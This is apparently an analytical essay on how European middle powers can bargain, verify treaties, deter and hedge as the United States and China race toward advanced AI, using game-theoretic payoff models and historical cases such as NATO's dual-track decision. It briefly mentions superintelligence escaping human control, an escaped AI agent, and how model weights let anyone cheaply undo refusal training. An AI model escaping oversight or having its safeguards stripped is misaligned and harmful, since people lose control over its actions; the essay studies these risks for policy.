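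If Washington refused, middle powers would turn to China and sell it the chips and equipment instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider, but argues that middle powers without an alternative can only ask for favours.

For most European states the threat fails the first condition. China supports Russia's war, and Europe could lose its American protection against Russia if it broke with Washington. The Foreign Direct Product Rule and ASML's need for American parts would also make it hard for the company to redirect its machines to China. Washington would therefore have good reason to think Europe was bluffing. European governments could more believably make a smaller threat, such as refusing to tighten their controls on China any further, or adopting Chinese open-weight models where the security risk is low.

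The MATCH Act would weaken even that smaller threat, because Europe can't bargain with help that American law compels it to give. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. He could sensibly ask for guaranteed access to AI models in exchange for Dutch cooperation.

Leicht's argument relies less on threats. He advises middle powers to own the bottlenecks that remain when intelligence becomes cheap, including chipmaking equipment, robotics, industrial data and factories. AI multiplies what an economy can already do, so a superpower gains more from allies with a lot of industry. Suppose European factories make 60 units of goods. If AI raises their output by half, Europe contributes 90 units, and if AI triples it, Europe contributes 180. Better AI would therefore make Europe more valuable to the United States, as long as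 American companies can't quickly build the same factories at home. Unlike a threat to withhold machines, this strategy also helps Europe if no dispute happens or if AI matters less than expected.

### How long the leverage would last

Advanced AI could eventually help its owner replace European suppliers. Suppose that copying ASML's machines would normally take four years of research and then four years of building factories and supply chains. If AI made the research ten times as fast and the building twice as fast, the total would fall from eight years to about two years and five months. Leicht doubts that superpowers will replace every supplier, because even a country that could make everything itself would gain by concentrating on what it does best. That is a good argument about ordinary trade, but it is weaker for a product that a rival has threatened to withhold, since governments will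 pay a great deal to avoid depending on that rival.

Leicht and Forethought therefore advise middle powers to bargain early. But an early agreement has to last longer, and later governments may not honour it. For example, the Biden administration's promise to let 18 partners buy chips almost without restriction lasted about four months. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a presidential promise, though a president could still ignore it in an emergency.

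Europe can reduce this risk by delivering its side gradually. If ASML maintained its machines and Europe supported export controls only as long as Europe had access to AI, either side could stop cooperating if the other broke the agreement. This would protect Europe until the United States no longer needed the machines. Forethought suggests then relying on AI systems that refuse to help their owner dominate other countries, but this safeguard would be very hard to verify.

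Europeans may also fail to bargain together. The Netherlands has ASML, Germany has more carmakers to lose, and Poland or Estonia might give up a great deal to keep American troops. A superpower could offer one of them a separate deal or punish one as a warning to the rest. Sharing the losses would make it harder to divide them. If retaliation cost the Netherlands €6 billion and member states split the bill according to the size of their economies, the Dutch would pay only about €0.4 billion. The Commission says it will present a solidarity mechanism for countries facing coercion in December 2026. The mechanism would strengthen Europe's position most if governments agreed on the money before a dispute began, because a country under pressure will probably give in if it has to wait for 26 others to negotiate its compensation.

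## Agreements and deterrence that could prevent a monopoly

A bargain with a superpower protects Europe only as long as the superpower keeps it. European states would be safer if no country could use AI to dominate the others. Governments could try to achieve this by limiting the development of superintelligence, by persuading the leading state to restrain itself, or by threatening to sabotage any project that might produce a monopoly. All three approaches depend on verification, the technical and legal means of checking that a state keeps an agreement.

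### When a pause is in a state's own interest

The usual objection to a moratorium, an agreed halt to development, is that each state gains by continuing while the others stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this with a game in which two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. A pausing state takes full precautions, which slows it down, but it can still win.

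A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. When both make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)),

where *Δ* is its lead and *σ* is the uncertainty about the technology.

Suppose the states are equal, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1). A state that races alone then wins 82 per cent of the time. The model gives these average payoffs to one of the two states:

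| What the states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both states would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind. When *C* is 4, each state should do what it expects its rival to do. When *C* is 10, pausing is always better.

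The model also gives exact thresholds. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15/*σ*. A state should join a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*·*Q*·(1 − e^(−*B*)) / 0.15 − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ 0.85·*W*·*Q*·(e^*B* − 1) / 0.15 − 1.

For the equal states above, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing the race is less bad (*W* = 0.7), the first threshold falls to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has nearly the same effect.

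In an unequal race where the frontrunner would win 80 per cent of the time, the laggard joins a pause only when *C* reaches about 3.1. By then the frontrunner prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, so a mutual pause no longer requires trust. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, the frontrunner pauses once *C* reaches about 1, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* is about 3.7, so a frontrunner that pauses before then could lose its lead.

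Lowering the assumed risk from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, which is closer to researchers' median estimate for human extinction, raises the first threshold for equal states from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues chose the higher figure to include other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control. Anyone who accepts the 15 per cent figure and thinks extinction is at least nine times as bad as victory is good should want to pause when states are equal, so governments that race presumably doubt the risk.

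The model also fits a slower, safer race better than a lasting ban, because in it someone still wins when both states pause. It leaves out domestic politics and allows each state only one decision. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want to race. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and governments know it, rivals have good reason to attack the leading project or steal its results. Losing control of such a system would be as dangerous as defeat. Even a successful American project could endanger American democracy, because the few people running it would have overwhelming power at home.

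In their example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In the table's game between equal states, that threshold is 31 per cent when *C* is 4 and 79 per cent when *C* is 2. So the worse a catastrophe looks, the less a state needs to trust its rival to hold back.

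Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race despite the danger. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

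### What inspectors could and could not see

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects a voluntary moratorium largely because nobody could verify it. It argues that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The strength of this objection depends on what inspectors would have to check.

**Chips** are easiest to count when they are new, because very few factories make the most advanced ones. Governments could track shipments and require chips to report their location. ASML could also help, since it knows which factories have its EUV machines. But if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of 10 million chips, the missing 100,000 would still be 26 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4.

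Large **data centres** are hard to hide. Leicht's plan for a European developer implies a power draw of nearly 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips in one place would draw about 180 megawatts, as much as some 450,000 European homes. A cluster the size of Mistral's would need only about 7 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory. Satellites can find a large site, but they can't show what its computers are doing.

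**Training** is harder to identify, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers. Katzke and Futerman therefore seem too optimistic in thinking that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Inspectors would need access to code and operating records, which developers want to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect these on site and report only whether the operator had kept the rules. Both sides would first have to trust that system, and the idea is still speculative.

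**Finished models** can be tested for dangerous abilities, but finding none doesn't prove there are none. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, notes that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had changed the model. Showing that a country has no secret model would be even harder, and might require tracking most of its computing power.

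Better training methods would also weaken any limit based on computing power. If they halved the number of chips needed for a given model every year, a model that took 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 in five years. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspections could probably detect a very large project for some years, but a treaty would need regular revision and could not guarantee permanent safety.

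### A treaty begun by middle powers

Rendall and colleagues list several proposals for worldwide limits, including a global convention outlined by William MacAskill. European states could start one without waiting for the United States and China, by signing a treaty with Canada, Japan and other middle powers and leaving it open for the two superpowers to join.

Canada and its partners negotiated a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. By early 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left because of the threat from Russia. European states would face the same pressure to leave an AI treaty that bound them but not their rivals.

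Middle powers could enforce a treaty limit in their own data centres. But according to incomplete 2025 figures, the United States and China have about 89 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, so the treaty would cover only about 11 per cent even if every other country joined. Members could refuse to host a superpower's largest training runs, or withhold chipmaking equipment and market access from developers that broke the limit. These measures would slow new construction but would not stop work on chips already installed, and they would invite retaliation.

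The treaty's limits on training should therefore take effect only when both the United States and China join, but its members could begin inspections and incident reports at once. Europe would give up little by doing so, since it has no frontier project, and the early work would provide trained inspectors and tested rules if the two superpowers later wanted an agreement. In the meantime, the treaty would not stop either of them from training more powerful AI.

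### Promises by the leading state

If the superpowers won't stop, the leader could still promise not to abuse its position. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten other countries' survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. They want to reassure adversaries who might otherwise attack first. A believable promise could also help a moratorium, because it would make losing the race less frightening and so lower *W* in the model above.

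Such a promise has to hold through two possible changes. AI could make the United States so powerful that today's penalties no longer matter to it (the "power shift" problem). Its leaders, or their aims, could also change (the "type shift" problem). Spending money to show good intentions doesn't solve either problem, since an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate. A useful measure has to ensure that breaking the promise later would harm the United States, or make breaking it impossible.

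The paper is about American adversaries, so the last column below is an inference from the weaknesses it describes.

| Measure | Intended effect | What a European government could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty rules in model specifications | Models refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | The published rules and the behaviour of released models, but not secret versions |
| Hardware limits | Chips block certain capabilities | Very little yet; later, perhaps, chips in Europe |
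| Cautious appointments | Decision-makers have a record of respecting sovereignty | Their public record, but not how they would use new power |
| Rules for government use of AI | Officials have to follow a public process to remove safeguards | The rules, but not whether officials obey them |
| Oversight of secret weapons | More members of Congress learn about weapons derived from AI | The law, but not the weapons |
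| Limits on war powers | The president has to consult Congress before a first strike | The law and public votes, but not covert action |
| Escrow | The United States loses assets held abroad if it breaks its promise | Any assets held in Europe |
| Weapons that can only defend | The weapons cannot fire first | Almost nothing without inspecting the weapons and the rest of the arsenal |
| Automatic penalties | Important American systems shut down after a first strike | Almost nothing without access to those systems |

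**Model specifications** are documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Adding a rule to respect sovereignty would be easy, and a European testing institute could check compliance by asking released models to help with prohibited tasks. A refusal would not show whether a military version would also refuse. Even a model that obeyed the rule might help to invent a weapon that didn't need AI, or to build a successor without the rule.

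**Hardware limits** could be harder to evade, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. Blocking only the dangerous abilities would also be difficult, because an AI that is good at ordinary research can contribute to weapons research too.

**Institutional checks** have the advantage that American laws are public, but their wording can leave gaps. One earlier war powers bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week. A first strike by autonomous weapons might fall outside such a law, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert operations are even harder to check, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit advance notice to a few congressional leaders, and European governments would learn less than Congress does.

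**Escrow** would give Europe the most direct control. The United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country over which it had little influence and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A European state could count the chips itself, but losing them might be too small a penalty. If a tenth of America's chips were abroad and its capacity doubled every year, the United States could replace them in less than two months. It might also try to take them back by force.

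**Automatic penalties** have a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and it worked because Iran could not veto the result. A similar AI agreement would require Washington to accept a penalty that it could not later block, which seems very unlikely.

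Even a perfect promise of this kind would leave out much of what Europeans fear from the United States. A US government could respect Denmark's survival as a state and still cut off Danish access to AI services to win a trade dispute. Europe would need a broader promise that covered access and economic pressure, which are harder to define than a first strike.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states rely on threats rather than trust. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

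A state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. Its rivals would therefore want to disable the project before it succeeded, by covert sabotage if possible and by open attack if necessary. Because large data centres are difficult to protect, a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to seek dominance, so the threat might never have to be carried out.

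Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, but that governments must work to keep it stable. They recommend that governments state which projects they would not tolerate and how they might respond, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes an ordinary AI service for a threat. The standoff is supposed to be temporary, giving both sides time and a reason to agree on better verification.

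*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, examines the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and its comparison with nuclear deterrence. That comparison has a serious weakness. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike first, based on what it thought its rival was about to achieve.

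AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the related objection that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. Suppose only one of ten large AI projects is a bid for dominance. An intelligence service recognises a real bid 80 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects a harmless project 20 per cent of the time. On average it would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones, so acting on every alarm would mean attacking more harmless projects than dangerous ones.

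Sabotage might also fail. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and continued enriching uranium. A damaged AI project could likewise restart in greater secrecy.

European states are badly placed to use this kind of deterrence. They have far fewer intelligence satellites than the United States and would struggle to judge how close a Chinese project was to success. Sabotaging an American project would mean attacking the country that protects most of them. Britain and France could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a training run, so a European threat would probably not deter anyone.

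They would still suffer if others used it. An attack on an American developer could interrupt services that European hospitals and companies use every day. A European frontier project might also become a target. MAIM would also increase the danger to countries that host American data centres. Cheap hydropower and empty land make northern Norway and Sweden attractive for the remote sites it calls for, but those regions are close to Russia's northern bases. Host governments should at least insist that Washington consult them before it threatens a rival's AI programme.

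Two of the three RAND authors have since helped to develop alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on measures that stabilised the Cold War and want to discourage conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. An enemy gains less from attacking a system that can recover quickly. This approach suits Europe much better than MAIM, since reserve models and spare computing capacity threaten nobody and would help in an attack, an accident or a cutoff.

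### The diplomacy of 2026 and Europe's seat

Roussel and colleagues believe a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to opinion polls and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in Britain in 2023. These are good evidence of concern, but they don't show what leaders would give up for a moratorium.

American companies went further in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026), but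 neither company promised a moratorium.

President Trump rejected new restrictions, saying that a smart president was all the country needed to control AI. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the superpowers are already in an all-out race. China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and the US government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could lead China to start one.

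After Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the talks simply an AI dialogue. The channel could help prevent a runaway test from looking like a deliberate attack, but it does not limit development or set up inspections.

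On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has provisions on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It might reduce accidents, but it gives foreign governments no way to verify American restraint.

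Europe has no seat in the US–China dialogue, and no European company signed the accord. Britain and France have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which Altman and Amodei briefed on 23 September. The two countries can raise the subject there, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding resolution.

European governments have a better chance of joining the technical work. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models, so its staff would be well suited to be among the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. Europe could also ask the United States and China for its own incident channels, because a government trying to tell an escaped AI agent from a deliberate attack can't wait for those two countries to inform each other first.

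## How a state can hedge and still cooperate

The superpowers might never agree to limit AI, or might break an agreement, so European states need protection that doesn't depend on one. But some kinds of protection alarm other governments and make an agreement less likely. A state that wants both protection and an agreement has to consider other governments' fears when it chooses its precautions.

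### What hedging means

Hedging means continuing to deal with a partner or rival while insuring against its hostility. At first, scholars applied the term mainly to Southeast Asian countries' responses to a rising China. *Getting hedging right* (Kuik, 2021) describes a hedging state as one that avoids taking sides and pursues opposite measures towards competing powers, so that it has a fallback position.

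*The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging* (Kuik and Jamil, 2024) distinguishes hedging from balancing, in which a state resists a rising power by arming itself or joining an opposing alliance. Hedging also differs from neutrality, because a hedging state makes deals with both sides instead of staying out of the contest.

Under Kuik's definition, NATO members cannot fully hedge because they have already taken a side. *Hedging as Risk Management* (Haacke and Ciorciari, 2022) offers a definition that suits Europe better, in which states balance against clear threats but hedge against risks in their relations with stronger states. By that standard, most of Europe balances against Russia and hedges against China and the United States. EUISS (2025) likewise describes European defence policy as hedging against uncertainty about Washington. But a definition that counts every mixture of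 cooperation and caution as hedging explains nothing because, as T.wai suggests, almost every country would fit it.

Hedging can fail badly. Korolev, in *When Hedging Fails*, compares Georgia and Ukraine, which tried to deal with both Russia and the West and suffered serious harm to their sovereignty, with Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines, which have so far avoided choosing between China and the United States. He argues that hedging is easy while the contest between the great powers is undecided, but that once it intensifies, a hedging state needs much better protection and its leaders' mistakes do far more harm.

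AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) predicts something similar in AI. Middle powers can deal with both superpowers if the superpowers treat AI as a product to sell, but will have to choose one as a patron if the superpowers restrict access to their best models for military reasons. Both arguments suggest that Europe should build its protection while it still has a choice.

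### Why protection can frighten others

A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its imports, but the same fleet could seize German trade and colonies. Such a dilemma can arise even when neither side wants war. A government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will take the other side's alarm as proof of bad intentions.

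Jervis proposed two tests of how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether defence has the advantage over attack, which depends partly on how much a defender must spend to offset each euro an attacker spends. By this measure, a defender against Shahed drones has the advantage when using cheap interceptor drones but not when using Patriot missiles. The second is whether outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. They can recognise a fortress as defensive because it can't invade anybody, but a tank could be meant for defence or attack.

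| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell the difference** | Arms races, and pressure to strike first | Some mutual fear, but states can often be safe together |
| **Outsiders can tell the difference** | Peaceful states can show their aims, but aggression may still succeed | Safest for everyone |

The danger from AI depends on how it is used. Cyber conflict is close to the most dangerous case for the next few years, because attackers can use new models faster than defenders can repair their systems, and the same tools are used for both attack and defence.

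Nuclear submarines have been much safer. Jervis noted that one side's submarine missiles are not the main weapon against the other side's submarines, so each can build more without threatening the other. He thought navies were unlikely to become very good at finding submarines. If AI made the oceans easier to search, attackers would gain the advantage there too.

### How much trust restraint requires

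Suppose two states can each either hold back, by limiting dangerous AI work and continuing to trade, or race for an advantage. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both states prefer that both hold back, but a state that expects the other to race will race too.

If the other state holds back with probability *p*, holding back yields 4*p* on average, while racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than 2/3.

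More generally, let *L* be what a state loses by holding back when the other races, and *G* what it gains by holding back when the other does too. The trust it needs is

*p* = *L* / (*L* + *G*).

| | No hedge | Defensive hedge | Hedge that also helps an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The other races alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
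| Trust needed | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A defensive hedge, such as a tested reserve of AI models, reduces the harm a state suffers if its partner betrays it, and so lowers the trust it needs to cooperate from 2/3 to 1/2. But if the same equipment would help the state exploit a trusting partner, racing alone becomes more tempting, and the threshold returns to 2/3.

A hedge also changes how much the partner must trust Europe before it cooperates. If a European reserve reduced the partner's payoff from betraying Europe from 3 to 2.5, the trust required would fall from 67 to 57 per cent. If the hedge could instead hurt the partner, lowering its payoff when betrayed from 0 to −1, the trust required would rise to 75 per cent, and the partner would have more reason to doubt Europe's restraint.

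A hedge can also weaken a state's reason to cooperate by making rivalry less harmful to it. If a frontier project raised the payoff from being betrayed to 1 but also raised the payoff from mutual racing to 3, the threshold would again be 2/3. Jervis thinks a state is best placed to cooperate if it suffers little when others cheat but a great deal when cooperation collapses.

Trust isn't enough if a state gains more by racing alone than by mutual restraint. For example, racing alone might be worth 5 to a state, mutual restraint 4 and mutual racing 2. In a single round, racing is then always better. In repeated rounds, a state that cheats gains 1 once but loses 2 in every later round, because its partner stops holding back. Restraint is worthwhile if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage may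 believe there will be no later rounds, which would remove this reason to cooperate.

The model's most important omission is that Europe is weaker than the other players. Washington's choice depends mainly on what it expects from Beijing, so European restraint may hardly affect it. Betrayal could also harm Europe far more than it would harm a superpower. If Europe's payoff from cooperating and being betrayed were −4, it would need to be 86 per cent confident that the other side would cooperate. A hedge that raised that payoff to −1 would lower the required confidence only to 75 per cent. One advantage of being weaker is that Europe's AI programmes are less likely to frighten anyone.

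The game also leaves out third countries, misunderstandings and everything between full restraint and an all-out race. Governments may leave out even more. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, but never mentioned that neither might.

### Which European hedges are defensive

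The table applies Jervis's reasoning to six measures.

| Measure | Does it make others less safe? | Can outsiders tell its purpose? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | No | Yes, once the repair is public | Keeping some flaws secret |
| Backup systems | No | Yes | Very little |
| Secure computing for a reserve | Hardly, at 10,000 chips | Partly | A much larger or hidden site |
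| Frontier project | Possibly, if it nears the lead | Not without inspection | Secret military work, or open testing |
| Offensive cyber forces | Yes | No | Strict limits that outsiders can check |
| Ban on lithography exports | Yes, the target | Yes | Holding it back as an answer to a cutoff |

Fixing software flaws and maintaining backup systems are the best hedges. A fix to widely used software also protects hospitals in Russia and China. If a European ministry can switch to another AI model, the United States loses only the ability to exploit the ministry's dependence on American AI.

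Secrecy can turn defensive work into preparation for attack. Suppose a government uses AI to search its own software and finds 1,000 flaws. Reporting them all would be purely defensive, but keeping 50 secret would give it 50 possible ways into foreign networks, and outsiders couldn't tell which it had done. Some offensive knowledge is hard to avoid, because defenders have to know what an attacker could do. Jervis noted that navies likewise have to study submarine hunting to find out whether their own submarines are safe.

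For computing, scale matters more. A reserve of 10,000 chips could train a model, since Mistral trained one with fewer. Other governments can tolerate such a reserve because the model would be well behind their own systems. They would have more reason to worry about a site with a million chips, or a smaller one that Europe had tried to hide.

Strong protection can threaten other states. Jervis observed that when peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate, defending one side's cities endangers the other. Something similar could happen if the superpowers relied on threats of sabotage to stop each other's AI projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A frontier project inside a mountain would then look like an attempt to escape sabotage. A protected data centre that ran hospital software would be much less alarming if outsiders could confirm what it was used for.

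A lithography ban is easy to recognise, but it protects Europe by weakening somebody else. It may also lose its effect if the target develops its own suppliers, as South Korea did after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019 (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). A ban that Europe would impose only after a complete cutoff is less provocative, because the other side can avoid it by continuing to supply Europe.

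### Arming while negotiating, 1979 to 1987

European governments have tried before to arm and negotiate at the same time. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe but not the continental United States. The deployment made Western Europeans doubt the American nuclear guarantee.

On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers adopted the dual-track decision. They planned to deploy 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, and offered talks on limiting such weapons. They also announced the withdrawal of 1,000 American nuclear warheads in the communiqué of their *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers* (1979). According to German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979), the new missiles would arrive from 1983 if the Soviet Union had not stopped deploying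 SS-20 missiles by then.

Talks began in November 1981 but produced nothing. In November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment, and Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later the two superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 (Brookings, 2016). For the first time, an American treaty let each side's inspectors work on the other's territory (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

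People still disagree about why NATO's decision worked. ENRS's *NATO's double-track decision* argues that the Soviet Union could neither give up its missiles nor afford a technological race, so the decision began the Soviet Union's decline as a superpower. The New Republic disputes the related belief that President Reagan's toughness won the Cold War.

The dates suggest that NATO's missiles alone did not produce the treaty, because the first ones arrived in 1983 and the treaty came only in 1987. The most important change in between was Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. His concessions gradually cost him credibility with Soviet military hardliners, according to a conference report in H-Soz-Kult, so another leader might well have refused to make them. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, also wanted to solve small problems first, as the historian Kieninger describes. NATO's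 missiles probably still mattered, because without them the West would have had much less to offer in exchange for 1,846 Soviet ones.

The policy was also dangerous. A Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, so it looked suitable for a surprise attack. The cruise missiles took hours, so they were less threatening in this way. In November 1983 a NATO exercise, Able Archer, alarmed parts of the Soviet military, though historians dispute how much.

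Europe would find it hard to repeat the policy in AI. NATO was offering to give up American missiles, which inspectors could count and destroy. Europe has no frontier model of comparable value to trade, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. But Europe can still use the basic method of saying publicly what it will build and what would make it stop.

### Five rules for hedges that others can accept

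Suppose several European states plan a shared reserve of 50,000 chips, with engineers who could update its models in an emergency. The states could follow five rules to avoid alarming others, although each rule has weaknesses.

**A state can announce what its computing reserve is for.** An announcement is easy to make, so it proves little by itself. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear it, but Moscow was not reassured. A statement is more believable if the equipment is used in a way that matches it, for example if most of the reserve's chips serve hospitals and ministries every day. The Korea Economic Institute's *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) describes hedging states as deliberately ambiguous. Europe can be ambiguous about how it would respond to a war over Taiwan, but it gains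 nothing from being vague about what its computers are for.

**Admitting inspectors.** Jervis argues that inspection helps most when each side would cooperate if it trusted the other. It relieves present fears and gives warning of later cheating. A reserve that runs open-weight models has few technical secrets, so Europe could open it more easily than an American company could open its laboratory. Inspectors might learn how to sabotage the reserve, but Europe could show them operating records and samples of its work without revealing the full security plans. Inspections should last as long as the commitment does. Those under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Anderson and Nelson (2019) study the treaty's early success and slow erosion for ways to make future agreements adapt better to change.

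**The coalition can tie expansion of its reserve to named events.** It could say it will double the reserve if a supplier withholds its general-purpose models from Europe for more than 30 days. This gives the supplier a reason to restore access sooner and reassures others that the reserve won't grow without limit. But a supplier could restore access on day 29, or offer Europe weaker models without ever withdrawing any. Governments should therefore use events that everyone can see, and let ministers review the decision before an automatic expansion starts.

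**Reversible steps make it easier to hedge and still cooperate.** Governments can rent spare chips to companies or cancel the next order, but they can't recall published weights or make engineers forget what they have learned. If the coalition buys its chips in five batches of 10,000, it can stop after any batch, and its partners can respond before the programme becomes large. Jervis argues that small exchanges also make agreements safer, because a state that is cheated in one loses little. But the chip reserve shouldn't be too easy to undo, since it would offer little protection if a finance minister could sell it in a week.

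**States should act jointly.** Jervis observed that fear of a common danger holds coalitions together better than the hope of conquest, because partners quarrel over the gains. A single dominant country has been behind most major campaigns of expansion. A reserve that needs the consent of Finland, Spain and Japan would therefore be hard to use aggressively. It could also be hard to use quickly, so members should agree beforehand who can switch it on in an emergency.

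These rules reduce fear only if the other side wants a tolerable outcome. They won't restrain a government that intends to dominate Europe, and a full account of the reserve's limits might help it. Military cyber defence and the locations of critical backups should therefore stay secret, although secrecy makes them harder to explain.

### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers could hedge and cooperate through the same organisation. Members would share computers and tested models, inspect one another's sites, and negotiate with the superpowers over access and safety rules.

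Liu favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths, in which each country would lose by cutting off the others. Her example is the supply chain for light-based components in AI chips. France's Soitec makes the base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor makes the wafers, and America's Lumentum and Sweden's Sivers specialise in lasers. The group includes an American company, so such networks don't have to exclude the United States.

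Brookings proposes that members get access to shared computers and technology in proportion to what they contribute, and that a large majority decide major spending so no single country can block it. Members could still work with American or Chinese firms, but could not divert shared assets to them. They should also buy products together. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. Spending 1 per cent of that on jointly chosen AI systems would give suppliers €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories.

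Gaia-X, Europe's earlier attempt at a shared cloud, had many members and working groups but little capital, and no single organisation was responsible for a product. A new coalition should learn from this and start with something a hospital could use within a year, such as a common reserve model and a contract for running it.

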